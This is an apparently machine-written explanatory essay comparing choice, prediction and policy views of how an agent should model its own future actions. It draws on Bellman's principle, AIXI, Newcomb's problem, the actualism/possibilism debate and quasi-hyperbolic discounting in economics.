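# Should an AI agent treat its own future actions as choices or as predictions?

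## What it means to treat a later action as a choice or as a prediction

An agent that plans more than one step ahead has to assume something about its own later behaviour. A software agent that starts rewriting a large program, for example, assumes something about whether it will finish. Three answers to what an agent should assume recur in the work of economists, philosophers and AI researchers. On the *choice view*, the agent plans as if each later action will be the one it now considers best. On the *prediction view*, it plans around its best forecast of what it will do. On the *policy view*, it picks one rule for all occasions at once and then follows that rule, even where a fresh calculation would give a different answer.

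A small example shows the difference between treating a later action as a choice and treating it as a prediction. An agent can start a two-stage job. Finishing the job is worth 10, starting and abandoning it is worth -5, and never starting is worth 0.

On the choice view, the agent sees that finishing (10) beats abandoning (−5) at the second stage, assumes it will finish, and starts, expecting 10. On the prediction view, it estimates the probability q that it will finish. The expected value of starting is 10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5, so the agent starts only if q exceeds 1/3. For example, it starts if q is 50%, expecting 2.5, but does not start if q is 20%, because the expected value is −2. On the policy view, the agent compares complete plans, adopts "start and finish", and finishes at the second stage because that was the plan.

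The threshold of 1/3 depends on the stakes. If finishing gains G and abandoning loses L, then under the prediction view the agent should start when q is above L/(G + L). With the same gain, the threshold would rise to about 91% if the loss from abandoning were 100 instead of 5, and fall to about 9% if it were 1.

Moral philosophers have debated a problem with the same structure since the 1970s. Their standard case is Professor Procrastinate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits to Holly Smith. A student asks the professor to review a paper. If she agrees and does it, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never does it, the student gets nothing. She could write the review, but in fact she wouldn't. Possibilists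 hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course available to her. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. Both views have awkward results. Acting on the possibilist's advice produces the worst outcome, while actualism excuses her from a duty because she is disposed to shirk it. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman replace the fixed fact about what she would do with a probability and weight the outcomes by it, which is the same calculation as 15q − 5.

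An agent's estimate of q can be badly wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks, and to decide whether to take tasks on when failure was costly. Every model they tested was overconfident, and several became more so as they worked through multi-step tasks. Some became better calibrated and made better decisions after experiencing failure. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found the widest gap between estimated and actual success in Google's Gemini, which estimated its success rate at 77% when it was really 22%. If an agent in the two-stage job were equally wrong about q, starting would seem worth 6.55 when it was really worth −1.7. The comparison is loose, since Gemini gave its estimates after attempting the tasks and they concern success,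 not willingness to carry on. Still, an agent that follows the prediction view can make the choice view's mistake if it overestimates q.

### Policies, value functions and self-models

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, where a history is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far. In the two-stage job, "start, then finish" and "start, then abandon" are both policies. A policy may also be random, giving each action a probability.

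A *value function* gives the sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect from a given history onward if it follows a given policy. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy achieves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions, which are standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward.

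A *self-model* is the part of an agent's beliefs that assigns probabilities to its own actions. Most reinforcement learning agents don't have one. Meulemans and colleagues call the usual kind of agent "decoupled" because it has beliefs only about the world outside itself. Their "embedded" agent has beliefs about a universe that contains it, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else.

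With these pieces the choice view and the prediction view differ by a single operation. Write h for the history, a for an action, e for the observation that follows, u(e) for the reward that comes with it, and P(e | h, a) for the probability of that observation. Write m(a | h) for the self-model's probability that the agent will do a after h. Leaving out discounting, the value of standing at history h is:

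Choice view: C(h) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e | h, a) · ( u(e) + C(hae) )

Prediction view: F(h) = Σₐ m(a | h) · Σₑ P(e | h, a) · ( u(e) + F(hae) )

In both equations, the value now depends on the value one step later, and so on until the job or the agent's lifetime ends. C uses the highest value among the possible next actions, while F uses their average value, weighted by a forecast of which action the agent will take. At the second stage of the job, C is the larger of 10 and −5, and F is 10q − 5(1 − q).

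The agent on the prediction view still chooses its present action. It works out, for each thing it could do now, the expected reward plus the F that follows, and takes the best. Only the later steps are forecasts. (When the later step arrives it becomes the present one, and the agent then chooses that too. Whether the forecast and the choice will match is a real difficulty.)

Both equations describe agents that theorists have studied in detail. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent for arbitrary computable environments, plans with the maximum. A variant called Self-AIXI uses the average, with a self-model that it updates by observing its own actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) contrasts AIXI's search over all future action sequences with Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known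 Games* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

On the policy view, the agent computes the value of each whole policy from the starting point, chooses the one with the highest value, and from then on looks up its actions in that policy without calculating again. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who writes on decision theory, describes an extreme version called "binding", which effectively turns the later self into an automaton that executes the plan without deciding anything. An agent can also stick to a policy while still being able to reconsider it, and that case is more contested.

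### Conditioning and intervention

In the equations above, P(e | h, a) is the probability of an observation given an action, and "given" has two possible readings.

*Conditioning* means updating on the action as on any other observed fact, so beliefs about its causes change as well as beliefs about its effects. *Intervention*, written do(a), means setting the action from outside, so only beliefs about its effects change. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the difference in terms of a population. Conditioning compares the people who smoke with the people who don't, while intervention compares a world where everyone smokes with a world where no one does. Formally, an intervention deletes the equation that normally determines the action and puts a fixed value in its place.

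His running example is the smoking lesion, a standard case in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In many versions, smoking is harmless. Suppose half the population has the lesion, 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke, and 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers get cancer whether they smoke or not. The chance of cancer is then 74% conditional on smoking and 26% conditional on not smoking, but intervening on smoking gives 50% either way.

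Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, locate the whole difference in one factor. Let s be some hidden state of the world that may influence both the action and the outcome:

Conditioning: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

Intervention: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s, a)

*Evidential decision theory* values an action by conditioning on it, and *causal decision theory* values it by intervening on it. Causal theorists argue that an action under my control should not change my beliefs about things it cannot affect. Evidential theorists reply that if I am more likely to take an action in some hidden states than in others, then taking it is evidence about which state I am in, even if the action does not affect that state.

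An agent that conditions on its action needs a self-model even for the action it is considering now. To get from P(s) to P(s | a), it must assign a probability to doing a in each hidden state s. It must also give every action a probability above zero, because it cannot condition on an event it has ruled out. Everitt and colleagues build this last requirement into their model.

An agent that predicts its later actions must separately decide how to evaluate its present one. Suppose the agent in the two-stage job doesn't know whether it is the persistent type, which always finishes, or the flighty type, which never does. It gives itself a 30% chance of being persistent, and it believes that persistent agents start such jobs 90% of the time and flighty ones 30%. Given the same job and the same initial beliefs, its decision depends on whether it intervenes or conditions on starting. If it intervenes,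 q stays at 0.3, starting is worth −0.5, and it declines. If it conditions, starting is evidence of persistence, so q rises to about 0.56, starting is worth about 3.4, and it starts.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which conditioning and intervening give different answers is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and the agent knows all of this.

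| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that conditions on its choice computes:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

It takes one box. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes this way of choosing as asking which choice you would be happiest to learn you had made.

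An agent that intervenes reasons instead that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Let p be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent doesn't need to know p to choose.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that conditioning favours taking one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. A more delicate requirement is that the agent's choice must still be informative about the prediction after the agent has accounted for everything else it knows about itself. Neal discusses a story in which a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes.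 She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her decision then gives her no further information about what is in the box, so she should take both boxes under either theory.

Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem without a consensus. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 31.4% favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. One-boxers point out that people who reason their way end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the usual reply is that the problem rewards irrationality, and that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. Anyone who gives this reply accepts much of the policy view. Schwarz, who favours two boxes, calls it uncontroversial that anyone able to commit to one box *before*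 the prediction should do so. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) want a theory that recommends taking one box here and smoking in the lesion case. Neither conditioning nor intervening gives both answers. Versions of the problem that unfold over several steps are harder still.

### When the three views agree

The three views often recommend the same actions and assign them the same expected value. This happens when four conditions hold: the later self has the same goals and beliefs as the present one, apart from what it has learned in between; it calculates correctly; the action it selects is the one carried out; and nothing else in the world depends on a forecast of what it will do.

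We can see why by working backwards from the last step. If the later self shares the agent's goals, calculates correctly and can carry out the action it chooses, then an accurate self-model puts all its probability on the best action. The average value is then the value of that action, so F equals C at the last step. F must then equal C one step earlier, and so on back to the start. This holds even if several actions tie for best, since any mixture of them has the same value. The policy view gives the same result because the policy that looks best at the outset is still the best one at each later point it leads to. In the two-stage job, q is 1 and all three agents start, expect 10 and finish.

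An agent in that position has no reason to abandon the job, so any q below 1 means one of the conditions has failed. The agent may care more about its leisure at the second stage than it did at the first. Goals can also shift in less obvious ways. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is inconsistent over time, because the stretch of future it cares about keeps moving, whereas an agent with a fixed end date is not. The agent may also misjudge the remaining work, or an operator may stop it. The forecast condition can fail even when q is 1. For example, a client might pay in advance only if it expects the agent to finish. Once made, the payment gives the agent no further reason to finish, but the client's forecast may have depended on the agent finishing anyway.

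Evidential agents must meet a further condition, because their actions can be informative even when nobody forecasts them, as in the smoking lesion. If an agent's actions give it no information about the hidden state, conditioning on the next action and intervening on it give the same answer. Everitt and colleagues show this for the simplest case, where there is only one possible hidden state. They find that even then, an agent that conditions on its entire future policy may disagree with agents that condition or intervene on only the next action.

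## The case for planning as if every later step were still open

On the choice view, an agent values each situation it might reach by the best it could do from there. The main argument for this view comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions, rather than from optimism about how the agent will behave.

### Backward induction and Bellman's principle

Backward induction finds the best plan by starting at the last step. For every history that could lead to that step, the agent finds the best action and records its value. It then moves back one step, treats those values as the payoffs for reaching those histories, and repeats until it reaches the present. The equation for C in the previous section describes this procedure. Computer scientists call it the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed the method in the 1950s.

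According to Bellman's *principle of optimality*, whatever the first action of an optimal plan is, and whatever happens as a result, the rest of the plan must be optimal from there. To see why, suppose a plan has a 50% chance of reaching some history, and from there continues in a way worth 3 when a continuation worth 7 is available. Switching to the better continuation changes nothing earlier, so the chance of reaching that history is still 50%, and the plan as a whole gains 2. The original plan therefore wasn't optimal.

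An agent can therefore ignore every plan that continues badly from any situation the agent might reach, which saves a lot of computation. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, a plan must specify an action for each of 1,023 sequences of observations. That makes 2^1023 possible plans, a number with 308 digits, whereas backward induction needs about 350,000 comparisons.

Leaving later steps open also lets the agent plan to use information it doesn't have yet. Suppose the agent in the two-stage job will learn after starting whether the remaining work is easy or hard, with a 50% chance of each. Finishing is worth 10 if the work is easy and −20 if it is hard, and abandoning is worth −5 either way. If the agent had to choose its second action before starting, starting would be worth −5 whichever action it chose. If it can choose after learning how hard the work is, it will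 finish easy work and abandon hard work, so starting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5.

All of this is about which plan is best, and an agent could know the best plan and not follow it. But if the agent always takes the action with the highest C, the maximum is also an accurate prediction of what it will do. I think this is the best argument for the choice view, because the agent doesn't need to study itself when it makes its assumption about its later actions true by acting on it.

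### AIXI and unknown environments

So far the agent has known how its environment responds to its actions, but AIXI does not. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines AIXI as a policy that is optimal in a "universal mixture", written ξ. The mixture is a weighted average of all computable environments, typically with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. As observations come in, the environments that predicted them well gain weight.

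An average of environments is itself an environment, so backward induction works on it as before. For a lifetime of two steps, AIXI computes:

maxₐ Σₑ maxₐ′ Σₑ′ ξ(e, e′ | a, a′) · ( u(e) + u(e′) )

Here a and e are the first action and observation, and a′ and e′ are the second. This alternation of maxima and expected values is called *expectimax*. The second maximum comes after the sum over e, so AIXI plans to choose its second action using what it will have learned by then. The mixture ξ takes actions as inputs and gives probabilities for observations, not for the actions themselves. AIXI therefore has no way to represent a forecast of its own behaviour, unlike Self-AIXI.

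Leike and Hutter note that an optimal policy exists for any such mixture if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the discount weights have a finite sum. But "optimal" means optimal according to the agent's own beliefs, which can be very bad. They construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some arbitrary policy, but gives no reward forever once it deviates. AIXI then follows that policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is already very low. Since it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards.

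### Which assumption fails when discounting changes

The swap argument makes three assumptions. The value of the whole plan must rise when the value of a continuation rises. The swap must change nothing else, including the chance of reaching the history in question. And the later self must rank the continuations the same way the present self does, or it won't carry out the one the present self swapped in.

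The second of these assumptions fails when a predictor reads the agent's plan, because changing a later step can change what the predictor did earlier. Everitt and colleagues say that in the usual AI model, the environment has no information about the agent except its actions. They consider this accurate for a program playing chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world.

The assumption that an agent ranks its options the same way now and later can fail when its discounting changes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 that day than $110 the next. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + κ × delay, produces this reversal. With κ = 1 per day, the $110 is at first worth about 3.44 and the $100 about 3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the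 $110. After 30 days, the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100, so the agent takes the $100.

Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which discount schemes avoid such reversals. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. Its plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a single number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t from k onwards.

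This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. It is also necessary. Two rewards at different dates can be sized so that the agent is exactly indifferent between them at time 1. If the ratio of the two weights later changes, the agent will come to prefer one of the rewards, and a slightly different pair will make it reverse its plan.

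| Discount scheme | Weight on a future reward | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Shrinks by the same factor with each step | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | Full until a set date, then zero | Yes |
| Constant horizon | Full for the next H steps, then zero | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / (1 + κ × delay) | No |

An agent can therefore use almost any pattern of weights as long as it attaches them to dates. If the weights depend only on delay, only geometric discounting is consistent, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955.

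Inconsistency can greatly reduce an agent's reward. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. A geometric discounter with a factor of 0.9 per step collects the reward at the third step. Many game-playing programs also search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in games because few of them reward delay in this way.

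Their other example shows the choice view itself going wrong. An agent can take a safe option worth 8, or move on towards a plan worth 9. At the next step its weights will have changed, and it will prefer a quick reward that makes the whole course worth only 5 by its original weights. If it assumes that its later self will follow the plan, it gives up 8 for an imagined 9 and gets 5. (Economists call such an agent naive, and one that foresees the switch and takes the 8 sophisticated.)

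A defender of the choice view can reply that the discounting is at fault. The designer of an artificial agent can choose a consistent scheme, as Everitt and colleagues do by giving their agents a fixed lifetime. Small departures from consistency also cause limited losses. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the loss, measured by the agent's original weights. It is at most the sum of the step-to-step changes in the agent's weights, the difference between its first and last weights, and any value beyond the last step counted. Rounding errors in a geometric scheme, for example, can't cause a disaster. I find this reply convincing for discounting, but it doesn't help an agent whose later self fails for some other reason.

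### Professor Procrastinate

The professor from the previous section fails for another reason. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who gave the case its best-known form in 1986, stipulate that nothing would prevent the professor from writing the review. The professor has the time and ability but would keep putting it off.

The possibilist argument for accepting goes like this:

1. The professor can accept, and once she has accepted she can write the review. So she can accept and write.
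2. Accepting and writing has the best outcome of all the courses she can take.
3. A person ought to take the best course she can.
4. If a person ought to do two things together, she ought to do each of them.
5. So the professor ought to accept.

The actualist argument for declining starts from what she would do:

1. If she accepted, she wouldn't write, and the student would get no job offer. If she declined, the student would get a second-rate one.
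2. A second-rate offer is better than none.
3. A person ought to do whatever would in fact turn out best if she did it.
4. So the professor ought to decline.

Both sides agree that she could write the review and that she wouldn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about which of the things she can do should count as options when she decides.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they hold that she ought to decline and also that she ought to accept and write, although she can't do both. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they deny that this refutes them. If she did accept and write, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write after accepting, so she would no longer have a duty to decline. But their view requires them to reject the possibilist's fourth step and say that she ought to accept and write even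 though it isn't the case that she ought to accept.

Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, assign values to the outcomes in a similar case. Alice can go to her ex-partner's wedding and stay sober (+20), go and get drunk (−20), or decline and work on a paper (+15). If she went, she would get drunk. The possibilist compares 20 with 15 and tells her to go, while the actualist compares −20 with 15 and tells her to decline. If we weight the outcomes by probability, as in *Probabilism*, she should go only if her chance of staying sober is above 87.5%.

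### Objections to both views

The complaint that actualism excuses people for their vices gets stronger as the vices get worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

Some versions of actualism have even stranger results. Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, imagines that Alice is about to serve her rival a glass of arsenic. She could just as easily serve water, or drain cleaner, which would injure the rival without killing her. These versions compare serving drain cleaner only with what Alice would otherwise do, so they imply that she ought to serve it. An actualist can avoid this by comparing each act with every alternative, which makes water the right answer, but this change doesn't resolve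 the murderer case.

Possibilists would give the professor the same advice however bad the worst outcome was. A friend who knew her well would tell her to decline. Possibilists agree that the friend should say this, but they maintain that it is false that she ought to decline. They compare it to telling a contrary child to turn left because you need the child to turn right. Some add that the professor has a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write. That seems reasonable to me, but those who say it concede that anyone who knows she won't write should plan around that fact.

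Possibilism can excuse vices too. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give to charity tomorrow, which would be as good as anything he can do. In fact he will give only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Possibilists must allow him to play video games, since he could still give tomorrow. Similarly, on the choice view, an agent that assumes it will act well later in any case sees no value in anything that would make acting well more likely.

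### How much of the future is under present control?

Securitists, who hold a middle position called *securitism*, count a later act as an option now only if the agent can secure it now, meaning that some intention she could form today would lead her to do it. The professor ought to accept if firmly deciding today to write the review would lead her to write it, and decline if she would put it off whatever she decided today.

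Portmore argues that we shouldn't treat an agent's intentions as fixed when she has as much control over them as over her acts. His example is a doctor with two drugs, A and B. Both together will cure her patient, either one alone will kill him, and without them he will live on in pain. Out of malice, she is about to form the intention to give only A. If we hold that intention fixed, she shouldn't give A. But she could just as well intend to give both, so Portmore concludes that she should give A along with B.

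Securitism has a time-consistency problem of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross in which Sally's character is about to be corrupted through no fault of her own. The best intention she can form now will lead her to kill one person in five years, though when the time comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Portmore's version of securitism seems to imply that, as of now, she ought to kill one person in five years, but that when the time comes she ought to kill nobody. Ross's version avoids this conflict by requiring her, at every moment, to do the best she can at that moment.

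*Hybridism* separates what a person ought to do from what should guide her. Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations*, give the case of Gabi, who has $500. She could use it to save three lives tomorrow, but she would buy a games console instead, whatever she intends today. Knowing this, she buys the console today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. A securitist has to accept her excuse. Timmerman and Cohen say that she is still obligated to save the three people, and that a separate "ought", limited to what her present intentions can bring about, should guide what she does today. In one version of their view both oughts are moral obligations, while in the other only the first is, and the second is a matter of practical reason.

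| View | Later acts that count as under present control | Advice to the professor if she would put off the review whatever she intends today |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | All those she will be able to do if she takes the earlier steps | Accept |
| Actualism (simple version) | None; what she would do later is a fixed fact | Decline |
| Securitism | Those that an intention formed now would bring about | Decline |
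| Hybridism | The possibilist's list for judging her, the securitist's for guiding her | Decline, though she is obliged to accept and write |

The guiding "ought" is the one that matters to an agent making a plan, and hybridists agree with securitists about it. Securitism also suggests that a software agent can safely treat a later step as open if a decision it makes now will control that step, for example because the later process reads the decision and follows it. Otherwise, the agent needs another reason to expect the later step to go well.

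### What the assumption costs when the later self errs

If the agent in the original two-stage job will finish with probability q = 0.2, then on the choice view it expects 10 and starts, but it receives −2 on average.

At q = 0.2, the agent's estimate is too high by 12, but it loses only 2 compared with never starting. At q = 0.5, it still expects 10 and receives only 2.5 on average, yet it loses nothing, because starting was the right decision. The optimism does harm only when it changes what the agent does, which here means when q is below 1/3. The loss is larger when the agent has a good alternative. If it could have taken a safe job worth 6, it would have turned that down for an imagined 10, and its loss at q = 0.2 would be 8.

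Even a fairly reliable agent can have a q of 0.2. If finishing takes 31 further steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any slip ruins the job, it will finish about 20% of the time. The agent may also miss the best next action because an operator overrides it, not because it errs. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, assumes the best next action even if such overrides sometimes happen.

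The agent will also refuse help. Suppose it could buy, for a fee of 1, a safeguard that guaranteed it would finish. On the choice view, starting with the safeguard is worth 9 and starting without it is worth 10, so the agent declines the safeguard and receives −2 on average instead of 9.

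## The case for planning around what one will actually do

On the prediction view, the agent with a 20% chance of finishing buys the safeguard because it plans around its own likely failure as it would any other fact. Economists have studied this kind of planning most closely in cases where the plan fails because the later self could follow it but no longer wants to.

### Strotz's three responses

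Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan whenever he likes. Unless he discounts at a constant rate, he will usually depart from the plan. If he doesn't foresee this, he is *naive*, or in Strotz's word a spendthrift. If he does, he is *sophisticated*, and he can *precommit* by removing later options or attaching penalties to them. If he can't precommit, he can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", a strategy Strotz called *consistent planning*.

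Strotz argues that a person's future disobedience limits his plans just as his budget does. Just as someone with $50 doesn't compare baskets of goods that cost $60, someone who will spend his savings in March shouldn't compare plans in which he still has them in April. The same reasoning supports the prediction view in general, because an agent that assumes it will act well later may be choosing among plans it won't carry out. This resembles the actualist's case for declining the review.

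A sophisticated agent still works backwards from the last step, but it forecasts each later action from the preferences it will have then and values the results by the preferences it has now. In the equation for F, the self-model m puts all its probability on the action the later self will prefer, even if the present self would prefer another.

Strotz thinks it is irrational for the person to keep to his original plan once it is no longer the best one, but defenders of the policy view disagree.

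### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Most later work uses a simple model of shifting preferences that the economists Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968. In *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a person at time t values a stream of utilities u as

U(t) = u(t) + β · [ δ · u(t+1) + δ² · u(t+2) + … ]

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures *present bias*. If β is 1, discounting is geometric and the person is time-consistent. If β is lower, everything in the future loses a fixed share of its value compared with the present, but the person's trade-offs between future dates are unaffected until one of those dates arrives.

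*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. If future work counts half as much as present work, however far off it is (β = 1/2, δ = 1), the two options feel like 3.5 and 4 hours in February, but like 7 and 4 on 1 April. Someone who had planned in February to work on 1 April therefore puts it off when the day comes.

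### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare three people who differ only in present bias and in whether they foresee it. One is time-consistent, with β = 1. The other two have β = 1/2, but one is naive about it and the other sophisticated. None of them discounts the future in any other way. A cinema shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks, with the films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13.

In the first problem, each person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it, so the only thing that matters is which film they miss. On each Saturday they can write it or wait, but they can't commit to a later date. Anyone who hasn't written it before the fourth Saturday has to write it then.

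The time-consistent person writes the report in week 1 and misses the worst film. The other two compare the full cost of writing now with half the cost of writing on the date they expect to do it if they wait:

| Week | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, as the naive person sees it | Cost of waiting, as the sophisticated person sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (will write in week 2) | 2.5 (will write in week 2) |
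| 2 | 5 | 4 (will write in week 3) | 6.5 (will write in week 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (will write in week 4) | 6.5 (will write in week 4) |

The naive person always expects to write the report next week, puts it off three times and misses the best film, a loss of 13. The sophisticated person reasons backward from the last week. In week 3 she would wait, since the loss from waiting would feel like 6.5 and the loss from writing like 8. So in week 2 she knows that putting the report off would mean missing the week-4 film, and she writes it. In week 1 she can therefore expect to write it the following week, so she waits. She loses 5, which is 2 more than the time-consistent person and 8 less than the naive one.

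In the second problem, each person has a coupon for one film and no money for others. The pleasure is now immediate, and each of them compares the value of tonight's film with half the value of the one they expect to see if they wait:

| Week | Value of going now | Value of waiting, as the naive person sees it | Value of waiting, as the sophisticated person sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (will go in week 4) | 2.5 (will go in week 2) |
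| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (will go in week 4) | 4 (will go in week 3) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (will go in week 4) | 6.5 (will go in week 4) |

The time-consistent person waits for the film worth 13. The naive person plans to do the same but gives in during week 3 and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated person knows she would give in during week 3, so in week 2 waiting would only get her the film worth 8. She would count that at half value, as 4, so she would see the week 2 film, worth 5, instead. In week 1, waiting would therefore only get her the film worth 5, which she counts as 2.5, so she uses the coupon on the film worth 3.

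### How accurate self-prediction can hurt

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this unravelling to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players know they won't cooperate in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

A small present bias can cause a large loss. Suppose there are 30 weekly dates, the reward starts at 1 and grows by 8% a week, and β is 0.9, meaning that a person discounts the future by 10%. Waiting just one more week for 8% more is never worth it, so the sophisticated person takes 1 in the first week. The naive person plans to wait until the end, gives in one week early and gets about 8.6, out of a possible 9.3. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when rewards are immediate, the naive person's loss shrinks to nothing as β approaches 1, while the sophisticated person's loss can stay as large as the limits on rewards and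 costs allow. When costs are immediate, the two results swap, because the naive person can put off a chore indefinitely, each time for a small gain.

These losses count all dates equally, which a critic might say favors the long-run self. In the film problem, though, the sophisticated person also does worse by her own present-biased standards. In week 1 she would rather see the week-3 film, worth 4 to her after she halves its value for the delay, than the film worth 3 that she chooses.

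She can even choose an option that is worse than another in every respect. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person must do something once, on one of three dates. Acting on the first date brings no reward and a later cost of 1, acting on the second brings a reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, and acting on the third brings a reward of 1 and no cost. With β = 1/2, the sophisticated person acts on the first date. She would prefer to wait for the third, but she knows that if she waited she would act on the second, which on the first date looks worse to her than acting immediately.

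A defender of the prediction view has a good answer to the film problem. Given that the week-2 self will go to the cinema, the week-1 self is right to go now, since going is worth 3 to her and waiting is worth only 2.5. She is hurt by her week-2 self's foresight, not by her own. If she knew that her later selves would be naive, she would correctly predict that they would hold out until week 3, and she would wait. An agent that forecasts accurately therefore makes the best available choice at each moment, by its preferences at that moment. But someone designing an agent chooses how all of its successive selves will reason, so for the designer the unravelling is a real drawback.

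O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn against taking the extreme cases literally. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a little uncertainty about the other player can keep cooperation going for a long time, and they suspect that uncertainty about one's own later behaviour could similarly slow the unravelling.

### Paying to have fewer options

A *commitment device* removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Strotz had his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. In the film problem, the sophisticated person in week 1 expects a value of 3. A device that held her to the week-4 film would raise that to 6.5, so she would give up as much as 3.5 for it. The naive person expects to see that film anyway and would give up nothing. A sophisticated person doesn't always want such a device, though. In the report problem,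 she would give up nothing for one in week 1, because she already expects to write in week 2, which is the outcome she likes best.

A commitment device can also be part of the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe three dates with immediate rewards of 6, 11 and 21. With β = 1/2, a sophisticated person who can collect only one reward takes the 6. If she must collect two, at most one per date, she skips the 6, because she will then have to take both the 11 and the 21.

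An agent can learn to use a commitment device without a model of itself. *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (Ainslie, 2009) describes pigeons that got a small amount of food at once if they pecked a red key and a larger amount later if they didn't. Pecking a green key beforehand stopped the red key from appearing, and some of the birds learned to do this because they were rewarded for it. Ainslie doesn't credit them with knowing why it worked. An agent that plans, however, has a reason to remove an option only if it expects to misuse that option.

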